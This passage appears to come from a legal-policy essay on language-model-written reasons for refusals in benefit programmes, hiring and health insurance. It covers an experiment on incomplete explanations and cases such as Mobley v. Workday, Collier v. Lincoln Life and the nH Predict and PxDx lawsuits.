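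Language models used as reviewers had the same problem when asked only whether the explanations were true. Three models gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. When asked whether the application would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts mentioned, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored the useful explanation higher 97 percent of the time, while the weakest reviewer did so 67 percent of the time. An agency that audits its letters by checking whether the reasons are true will therefore miss this fault, and one that asks about the outcome needs a capable reviewer.

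The models themselves differed widely. Five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92 to 99 percent of the refusals with several reasons, and the small models in 23 to 70 percent. On the three benefit programmes alone, the ranges were 87 to 99 percent and 5 to 50 percent. The number of independent reasons made a large difference:

| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models asked for every rule | Frontier models |
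|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

An agency using a frontier model would rarely have this problem when there are two or three reasons, but about one explanation in six would still fail when there are four or more. Writing a chain of thought first also raised the scores of four open models, from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent.

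The "asked for every rule" column shows the results after adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to name every rule behind the refusal and "not only one". This added 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90 percent. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference.

The measure rewards long lists, because an explanation that cited every changeable fact in the file would always pass. Claude Opus 5.5 gave recourse 99 percent of the time, but about a fifth of the facts it cited were not part of any reason for the denial, and an applicant could waste months fixing one of them.

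These percentages don't estimate how many real applicants receive a misleading letter, because Arunkumar V sampled from all possible combinations of facts and counted each one equally, however rare it is among real families. He also simplified the rules. For example, his version of SNAP covers only one-person households, and the facts in his systems can change independently. A real family that sold its home would have the proceeds in the bank, which might push its assets back over $100,000.

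### When the model can't see the rules

An agency might give the drafting model only the application and the outcome, as a lender does when a separate scoring system makes the decision. Arunkumar V also tested this by removing the rules from the prompt. The score of Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, fell from 97 percent to 58 percent, and on public housing from 100 percent to 15 percent.

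The results for the small models were less consistent. Without the rules, some gave recourse up to 19 points less often and others up to 29 points more often. But the small models became 11 to 30 points less likely to cite a reason on which the rules had refused the application. Recourse probably improved in some cases because a model without the rules can't identify which unfavourable facts mattered, so it sometimes lists more of them and happens to include every reason for the refusal.

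Such a letter is poor evidence of why the application was refused under the rules, because the model was guessing. Anyone challenging the letter should request the prompt in discovery as well. The prompt would show whether the model was given the rules, the reasons, or only the word "denied".

The agency can do better by having software work out the complete list of reasons from fixed rules. Three small models that had given recourse in 23 to 40 percent of cases averaged 95 percent when the prompt contained every reason. But an agency that has the full list hardly needs a language model, since a template could print it.

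Briggs's lender can't use this solution if a language model made the decision, because there is no rule book from which to calculate the reasons.

### Whether the advice works as written

An explanation can pass the recourse test and still contain bad advice, because passing requires only that some change to the cited facts would work. For example, a letter might mention both the assets and the home but advise the family only to spend down its savings.

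To measure this, Arunkumar V had a model extract the specific changes that each explanation proposed, then ran the rules on an application with exactly those changes. When he asked three small models what the person should change, 81 to 86 percent of their explanations proposed a usable change, but following the advice led to approval in only 17 to 21 percent of cases. The advice worked about 60 percent of the time when the explanation had passed the recourse test and almost never when it had failed.

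He also asked 13 models, including two frontier ones, to write directly to the applicant at any length. Depending on the model, the advice worked in 8 to 56 percent of cases. These figures are rougher than the others because no one checked by hand how accurately the proposed changes were extracted.

Six language models playing the part of applicants mostly didn't look beyond the reason in the letter. When the explanation gave one reason, they chose changes that dealt with every reason for the denial in only 1 to 4 percent of trials, compared with 11 to 96 percent when it gave all the reasons. This is weak evidence about people, because a real applicant who owns a house might well phone the agency and ask whether that matters.

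### A true reason and the purpose of giving one

The letter to the public-housing family would satisfy a duty to state a true reason, because the family's assets were over the limit and that was enough for a refusal. In the terms used for Briggs's letter, it is sound evidence of the refusal's merit and of one of its causes. An expert who changed only one fact at a time could miss that cause, as with the loan applicant who had both a high debt ratio and a missed payment, because the refusal stands until both facts change.

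A duty to give reasons is also meant to help people correct or contest a decision, and the letter fails to do this. The family can't correct or contest a problem it doesn't know about. If the home falls under an exception that the agency overlooked, the family would have a good argument but wouldn't know to make it. If the agency miscounted the assets, the family could appeal, prove the mistake and still be ineligible because of the home.

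A Florida case shows that courts can take this purpose seriously. In January 2026, federal judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled on letters that ended people's Medicaid, the public health coverage for people on low incomes, because they earned too much. The class consisted of people whose letters left out the income figure the state had used or the limit it had applied (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law*, 2026). *Case Explainer* (2026), by Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, lawyers from an organisation that brought the case, quotes her finding that the letters lacked the detail people needed to "assess the accuracy of the decision and decide whether to appeal". She held that the constitutional right to due process required that detail.

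The judge's order requires the state to give the household size, the income it counted, the eligibility category and the income limit. One mother learned that the state might have failed to count everyone in her household only after her one-year-old had lost coverage and she had found a lawyer. She could have spotted that herself if the letter had given the household size. The state argued that people could get the missing information elsewhere, but its call centre blocked 54 percent of calls. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on November 4, 2026, as Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*.

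The ruling doesn't establish that an agency must give every independent reason. The dispute was about missing figures and confusing wording in letters that weren't written by AI, and it involved people who already had coverage, not applicants like the public-housing family. Still, an agency that gives only one of two reasons would find it hard to meet the judge's standard. A family told only about its assets can't assess whether the whole decision is accurate or whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

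Limits on the length of a notice can make this worse. According to the official comment on US credit notices, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a lender with five separate grounds for refusal could follow that advice and leave one out. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of benefit decisions name every reason or state that more than one applies. The second option is much weaker, especially if the agency prints the same statement on every letter.

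If they apply again and receive a second refusal letter, this time about the home, the family may suspect that the agency has changed its story. Both reasons were true from the start, but the first letter can't prove that. A record of every rule that applied on the day of the first refusal could prove it, if the agency kept one.

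## Hiring software: pretext claims and who holds the records

US courts let a job applicant use an employer's false explanation as evidence of discrimination. Many employment cases depend on whether the employer's stated reason was a pretext, meaning that it hid the real one. Courts developed this test for human managers, who usually know, or think they know, why they rejected someone. A reason written by a language model can be false without anyone at the company realising it.

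Suppose Carol Dunning, who is 58, applies for a dispatcher job at a freight company. A language model processes her résumé and returns "reject", with the reason "Limited recent experience with routing software." A recruiter confirms the rejection, and the company hires a 31-year-old. Dunning has used routing software every working day for six years, and she listed it on her résumé. The model's sentence is the only record of why the company turned her down.

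### The three steps of McDonnell Douglas

The usual sequence of proof comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green. The aircraft maker had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, who then joined protests against the company, including one that blocked roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics again, it rejected Green and cited the protests. The Court set out how an applicant like Green could prove discrimination without direct evidence. The applicant makes an initial case, the employer gives its reason, and the applicant can then try to show that the reason is a pretext.

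The initial case is easy to make. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed its elements in Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit over hiring software (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The applicant must belong to a protected group, be qualified and have been rejected. In addition, either similar people outside the group must have done better or other circumstances must suggest discrimination. Dunning can show all this with her résumé, her age and the age of the person who got the job, so she doesn't need the model's sentence.

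Under Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine (1981), the employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason but doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason is true. The evidence must be admissible, and the reason must be clear enough for the applicant to answer. If the recruiter testifies that she read the sentence about routing software and rejected Dunning because of it, the company has probably done enough, because her testimony concerns what she relied on.

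If the software sent the rejection without a recruiter's involvement, nobody can give that testimony. The company would have to offer the sentence as proof of why the model rejected her, and the sentence is weak evidence of that. A score alone could be even worse for the company. In Figueroa v. Pompeo (2019), a federal appeals court held that the State Department had not met its burden because it said only that a panel had ranked other candidates higher under broad criteria, and did not explain how the panel had applied those criteria to Figueroa.

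At the last step, Dunning could use her résumé to show that the reason is factually wrong. She could also look for younger people the company hired despite the same supposed weakness, or show that the company's explanation has changed. Courts treat shifting explanations as a sign of pretext because a person who acted for a reason can normally repeat it. A language model, however, can produce different reasons for the same file. If the company's lawyers prompt the model again after she complains, it may produce "salary expectations above range". Dunning's lawyer could then put both reasons to the jury, even though the change might be random and have nothing to do with age. The company would therefore be wiser to keep the model's original explanation than to generate a better one.

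### Why a false reason counts against an employer

The leading case is Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products (2000). The company said it fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a senior manager had told him he was so old he "must have come over on the Mayflower". A jury believed him, an appeals court threw out the verdict, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Reeves.

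In Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may find discrimination based on the employee's initial case and enough evidence that the employer's stated reason is false, but it doesn't have to. The Court had already held in St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993) that disbelieving the employer isn't enough by itself, because the jury must also believe that the employer discriminated on purpose. An employer can also win if the evidence makes clear that its real reason was different but lawful.

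The Court gave two grounds for inferring discrimination from an employer's false explanation. First, a jury may generally treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. Second, the employer is in the best position to give the actual reason, so if its explanation is rejected, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left.

Neither ground fits Dunning's case well. The recruiter didn't lie, and the company may know no more than Dunning does about why the model rejected her. The model might have reacted to her age without mentioning it, as models did with other traits in the loan and hiring experiments, or it might have missed a line in her résumé, and the sentence would be false in either case.

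### Can a reason be a pretext if nobody was hiding anything?

The company would argue that a pretext is a lie and that nobody lied. Several federal appeals courts accept an "honest belief" defence, under which an employer that sincerely acted on a mistaken reason has not discriminated, even if the mistake was foolish. Lin's 2024 order also helps the company. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had argued only that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, and under the case law she applied, such knowledge does not establish intent.

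One of Dunning's replies is that the honest-belief defence has limits, at least in some courts. In Smith v. Chrysler (1998), the Sixth Circuit required the employer to show that it had reasonably relied on the specific facts before it. A recruiter who had the résumé on her screen and didn't check it would find that hard to show.

Some courts don't require conscious bias either. In Thomas v. Eastman Kodak (1999), the First Circuit held that an evaluation could be discriminatory if it resulted from unthinking stereotypes, even if the evaluator hadn't consciously considered race. The shoppers who preferred the right-hand stockings were also sincere about their reasons. On this view, a court has to decide whether the stated reason is the true one, even if the evaluator sincerely believes it.

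Dunning might also argue that the company applied an age rule without knowing it. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court found discrimination, without requiring hostility to women, where an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because they live longer on average. If Dunning's expert changed only the dates that reveal her age and the model's answer became "interview", her lawyer could say that the freight company's system treated age as the employer in Manhart treated sex. The company would answer that the employer in Manhart knew what its rule was. It could add that the model may have taken an old graduation date as a sign of outdated training. Under Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), an employer motivated by a factor other than age has not intentionally discriminated by age, even if that factor often correlates with age.

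The person hiding the real reason for a rejection could sometimes work for the software vendor rather than the employer. At a hearing in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an applicant could sue the employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew about the screening. An employer that didn't know might give every applicant a sincere but false reason, while the vendor knew the true one. Lin used the example to explain why the law should cover vendors.

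Dunning has the better argument about what "pretext" means, since a stated reason can conceal the real one without anyone intending it to. But a false reason that nobody knew was false is weak evidence of intent, so the company has the better argument about what the pretext proves. Judge McMahon's refusal to let officials blame ChatGPT for the cancelled grants helps establish who is responsible for the stated reason, but not what anyone at the company intended. Dunning's position would be stronger if the company had already learned from its own tests that the model's reasons often didn't match its decisions, because it could then hardly claim to have honestly believed them.

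### Claims that don't depend on the stated reason

A disparate-impact claim avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't require intent. The applicant has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage to a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job or, in an age case, as based on a reasonable factor other than age. The sentence in Dunning's file might support that defence a little, since dispatchers do need to use routing software. But it can't explain why a model rejected older applicants more often than younger ones.

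The useful evidence is data showing how the tool treated thousands of people and which groups they belonged to. Individual qualifications matter less. Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that being qualified is not an element of the initial disparate-impact case, although it is when an applicant alleges intentional discrimination.

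*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give these claims lower priority. Applicants can still bring them privately, but two federal appeals courts have held that the federal age discrimination law allows only existing employees to do so. Lin disagrees with those courts. On July 6, 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

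### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using it rejected him more than 100 times. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates and choosing who advances. By contrast, Lin reasoned, a spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible if an employer uses it to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the program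 takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020. It is limited to applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, and whose result it either passed to the employer or used to reject them automatically. In July 2025 the judge included applicants screened with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

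On June 22, 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday ran its tools from its headquarters there. She kept a claim that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's response that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

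The disputed tools produce scores, labels or lists of people. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives the employer one of six results: strong, good, fair, low, pending or unable to score. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), citing Workday's court filings, says the other two tools are Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Neither the 2024 order nor the 2025 order describes a Workday tool that writes a reason for rejecting someone. Mobley therefore doesn't test model-written rationales, but it shows how hard it can be to obtain anything that hiring software produces.

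### Applicant data that Workday doesn't have to hand over

In 2025 Lin expected the records to be obtainable. Workday hosted the applicant data, its contracts let it access that data under a court order, and it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the employer agreed.

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. A party has to hand over documents that it possesses or controls, and control means a legal right to get them on demand. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their content, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The contracts have an exception for court orders, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that it didn't give Workday a legal right to get the data on demand.

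Lin sent back one question, which was whether Workday possessed the data anyway because it was on Workday's servers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the answer in July was no. The data was in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts barred it from freely accessing.

The plaintiffs can demand the records from the employers instead, but some employers told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. She also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell the public that it rigorously tests its products without showing the plaintiffs those results. Beeler did order Workday to produce demographic reports and federal contractor compliance documents about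 its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its hiring.

Workday now relies on gaps in the evidence. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and opposed the plaintiffs' request for broader classes. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it. Workday also makes the substantive argument that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

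The same rulings would probably apply to a model-written reason stored in an employer's account. Dunning knows which company rejected her and can demand the file from it, so this would matter little in her case. It could be a much bigger problem for a group suing one vendor over thousands of openings, because the group's lawyers might have to collect the reasons from hundreds of employers.

### The Eightfold suit: asking for the record itself

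Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for ranking candidates, on January 20, 2026, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and California law. They filed in a California state court, and the case now has a federal docket number, listed in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiles information about applicants, secretly scores their likelihood of success from 0 to 5, and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert". Neither the scores nor the labels are written reasons for a rejection. The plaintiffs also say they had no chance to see the reports or correct mistakes in them. LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes an interview in which Kistler said, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me."

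The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold's output is a "consumer report", the legal category that includes background checks, but they don't have to prove discrimination. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give the person a copy, and the company that compiled it must investigate any information the person disputes. An applicant would thus get the record without having to sue.

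Applicants have a separate right to request their file from the reporting company, but it is less useful for obtaining scores. The Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from that disclosure, and a forecast of success at work might qualify. A written reason such as "limited recent experience with routing software" would fit the exemption less easily, so an applicant might have a better claim to see the reason than the score.

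In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the Act doesn't apply to software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The argument is stronger for information applicants submit than for data Eightfold allegedly gathers from social media.

### How long an employer must keep a rationale

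Federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year after making the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the matter ends. The rule covers applications and other records "having to do with hiring", which would include the sentence about Dunning if the employer made or kept it. An employer could argue that it did neither if a vendor's tool displayed the sentence briefly and never saved it. That argument is weak if the employer's own recruiter ran the tool and acted on the output.

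California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated decisions in employment, effective October 1, 2025, that add "automated-decision system data" to the records employers must keep for four years. The term covers data that goes into such a system or results from using it, as well as data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. Applicants generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the records should still exist when a complaint is filed near the deadline.

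The California rules appear to cover written rationales, though they don't specifically mention them. If a model returns "reject" with a reason, the reason results from using the system, whether the model wrote it before or after the answer. The rules should also cover a saved chain of thought, and probably the employer's instructions to the model. The federal credit rule is less clear about reasons written after the answer.

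A separate model that only drafts the rejection letter may not be an automated-decision system, because it neither makes the decision nor helps a person make it. The letter would still come under California's general duty to keep employment records. But the wording doesn't clearly require anyone to preserve the vendor's model, and without that model Dunning's expert couldn't repeat the decision with different dates.

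Since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut law passed that year has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool, Mills reports, although the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. From October 2027, employers must also disclose the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. A rejected applicant could learn from the notice which product screened her, but not why it rejected her.

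## Health insurance denials: reasons given at the time and reasons given later

Several federal appeals courts hold the insurers of employer health plans to the reasons they gave the patient before the lawsuit. An insurer may therefore be able to use the model-generated rationale it gave the patient, but not a better one generated after the patient sued. In employment cases, judges usually let an employer offer a new reason for rejecting an applicant, though the employer risks a finding of pretext.

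### The rule in SEC v. Chenery

The rule against relying on later reasons began with government agencies. A court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. In the early 1940s the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let a utility company's managers convert shares they had bought while the company was reorganising, because it believed that earlier court decisions forbade the conversion. In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the Supreme Court read those decisions differently and threw out the order, even though the Commission might have had other good grounds.

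The Commission reconsidered the managers' case, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. In a 2020 case about DACA, a programme that protects some immigrants who came to the US as children, the Court held that an agency may either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision. It refused to consider new reasons that a later Homeland Security secretary had added nine months after the department cancelled the programme.

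### Collier and employer plans

Chenery doesn't bind private companies. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most private employers' benefit plans and requires a plan that refuses a claim to give "the specific reasons for such denial" in writing and to offer a full and fair review.

In *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company of Boston* (Paez, 2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered reasons that an insurer first gave in court. Vicki Collier stopped work in 2018 because of pain. Lincoln twice refused her disability benefits, saying she didn't meet the plan's definition of disability. When she sued, Lincoln argued for the first time that she wasn't credible and had no objective medical evidence, and the trial judge agreed. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a judge can't adopt "post-hoc rationalizations that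 were not presented to the claimant", even when the judge owes the insurer's decision no deference.

Two doctors who assessed Collier for Lincoln had already questioned her credibility in their reports, but Lincoln left those passages out of its final letter. The rule therefore depends on what the insurer told the claimant, not what was in its files. An insurer that logs one model-written reason and sends the patient another can't later use the logged reason to defend the denial.

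The decision gave Collier a new review by the trial judge, not her benefits. Lincoln could apparently still argue that special equipment would let her work, because its denial had mentioned equipment. A claimant who doesn't object to a late reason may lose the right to do so. An insurer may also introduce a new reason during its internal appeal if it gives the claimant a reasonable chance to respond. In Perez v. Unum (2023), the Ninth Circuit found nothing wrong where the trial judge's reasoning matched the insurer's denial letters. Insurers might respond by writing very broad letters, but Paez held that Lincoln's boilerplate about the definition of disability was not a specific reason.

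Paez cites decisions from five other appeals courts that also object to new reasons in litigation. In Harlick v. Blue Shield (2012), the insurer had refused to pay for residential treatment of anorexia, saying the plan didn't cover residential care. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument and didn't let the insurer argue instead that the treatment had been medically unnecessary.

### Three reasons for refusing one scan

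Suppose Daniel Ortega, who has back pain, asks his employer's health plan to cover an MRI scan. On March 3 the insurer's language model returns "deny", with the reason "No record of physical therapy." A doctor approves the denial, and the denial letter repeats that sentence. Ortega appeals with records of eight weeks of physical therapy. On June 10 the model processes the file again and returns "deny", this time with the reason that a scan would not change his treatment. He sues. In November the insurer's lawyers prompt the model for a justification they can use at trial, and it produces a third reason, that his symptoms are out of proportion to his examination results.

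Under Collier, the insurer can defend the refusal with the sentence about therapy because it put that sentence in the letter. It can use the June reason only if it sent that reason to Ortega before the final decision and gave him time to answer. It cannot use the November reason, which came too late.

If the log is genuine, the timestamp on the March rationale helps the insurer by proving that the rationale was written before there was a lawsuit. It doesn't prove that missing therapy records caused the model to refuse the scan. The model might have refused because the file mentioned an old diagnosis of depression, then written the sentence about therapy a fraction of a second later because missing therapy is a common ground for refusing a scan.

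The June result is better evidence than the March timestamp of whether the missing therapy records led to the refusal. The insurer unintentionally ran something close to an experiment when it gave the model the same file with those records added, and the model still refused. The missing records may never have mattered. There could also have been two grounds from the start, as with the family that had both too much money and a home, or the model may give different answers on different days. Running both versions of the file several times would help to separate these possibilities.

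A reason given late may still be true. The mismatch between Ortega's symptoms and his examination may have influenced the model's decision in March. A court following Collier would still refuse to uphold the denial on that ground, because the rule protects Ortega's chance to answer, and he never had one. Ortega might also use the change of reasons against the insurer. In Abatie v. Alta Health & Life Insurance (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that inconsistent reasons can make a court more sceptical of an insurer that both decides claims and pays them.

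Ortega can see the March log without suing. Labor Department rules entitle him to free copies of any record "generated in the course of making the benefit determination", whether or not the insurer relied on it. A rationale that the insurer saved alongside the denial seems to qualify, even if the model generated it after its answer. The November text was not part of making the determination, so this rule wouldn't entitle him to a copy.

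### nH Predict: an estimate of days

The best-known lawsuits over automated health insurance denials involve two software tools. One produces estimates and the other checks whether codes match. Neither writes the reasons for a denial, which come from people or templates.

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay. Its customers are Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy the patient will need and where similar patients went afterwards.

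Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used an AI tool's estimates in place of doctors' decisions, although it had promised in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

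A patient whose nursing-facility coverage is ending gets a standard Medicare notice with the end date and instructions for appealing. A detailed explanation follows only if the patient appeals. Potter reports the patients' allegation that only about 0.2 percent did. If that is right, almost everyone received an end date without a detailed reason. Under the Medicare procedure, those who did appeal received a reason written after the decision.

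The patients' *Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges that many patients received denial letters that gave their eligibility for traditional Medicare as the sole reason. Everyone in a Medicare Advantage plan is eligible for Medicare, so that reason would not explain why one patient's coverage ended and another's continued.

The claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate also comes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If patients appealed 0.2 percent of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. The figure also measures only whether the denials were justified, not whether the software caused them.

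### What UnitedHealth must hand over

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) granted the patients much of the discovery they sought. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, why naviHealth built it and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce its internal AI review board's documents about the tool, and performance, pay and discipline records for the staff who make recommendations about care. The order covers the period from 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so that the patients can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool.

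The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. This suggests the tool may have increased denials, but naviHealth took over the reviews when the tool came into use, so the increase could have come from new reviewers or stricter policies.

UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a claim for breach of contract. Without them, the patients' experts can't re-run the tool on Lokken's file, but they may not need to. If they get the estimates for enough patients, they can compare the predicted discharge dates with the dates coverage ended. A close match across thousands of patients with different recoveries would be good evidence that UnitedHealth relied on the estimates, whatever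 reason the explanations gave. Accurate estimates would produce some of that match even if UnitedHealth hadn't relied on them, so the experts would also have to look at patients who recovered unexpectedly badly.

The patients' other contract claim is that the company failed to disclose accurately why it refused care, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Letter from Defendants* (2025). The judge has limited the case to breaches of the coverage documents, which promise a written statement "that explains why we said no". UnitedHealth replies that it has produced the notices and explanations sent to the named patients, and that the patients haven't linked their other discovery requests to this alleged breach.

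No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Humana, which also used naviHealth's tool, faces a similar class action.

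### PxDx: a match between two codes

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether Cigna's policy covers a procedure for the diagnosis code on the bill. If it doesn't, the system sends the claim to a company doctor, who can approve the denial. Patients allege that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files. According to their complaint, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

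*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) concerns plans that required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of the system met this requirement. Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. It does suggest that a doctor's signature on Ortega's denial wouldn't be enough if the doctor did no more than click.

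Cigna's medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. If so, the letter may accurately describe the software's part in the refusal, since PxDx checks for mismatches between the codes and the policy. The patients object mainly to the process. A letter can accurately explain why the software flagged a claim and still leave the patient believing that a doctor had considered it. The alleged gap is different with nH Predict, because a detailed explanation would discuss the patient's need for skilled care and might never mention the software's estimate.

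The letters also affected who could sue. Three of the six patients had no PxDx letter in their records, so Drozd found that PxDx hadn't handled their claims and dismissed their challenges to its use. The patients argued that Cigna often hid the system's role, but they offered no evidence of this. Drozd's inference is sound only if Cigna's letter system never failed, and the evidence for that came from Cigna. Some of Randall Rentsch's legal claims were too late, partly because a 2016 letter had indicated that PxDx processed his insurance claim, although he says he learned about the system from a ProPublica article in 2023.

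Drozd dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the care. He let some of the patients proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August, and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed that the patients file for class certification by October 29, 2026 and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027.

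### Who has to decide, and who has to explain

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision. A tool that assists in the review must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on group data. The Cigna patients rely on an older part of the same statute, which already reserved such denials for qualified professionals. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also passed restrictions on automated denials in 2025.

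These state laws do not cover many health plans. ERISA generally prevents states from regulating plans that employers fund themselves, and federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage. The judge in Lokken dismissed most of the patients' state-law claims because federal Medicare law displaced them.

A physician or other suitable professional must review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity, and the plan must consider the individual patient's circumstances. A denial notice must also give specific reasons. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending nursing care.

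These rules control who decides, but they don't stop a language model from drafting the explanation. A doctor could decide to refuse Ortega's scan and have a model write the explanation, which might give a clinical reason that the doctor never considered. In an ERISA case, the insurer would still be held to that reason.

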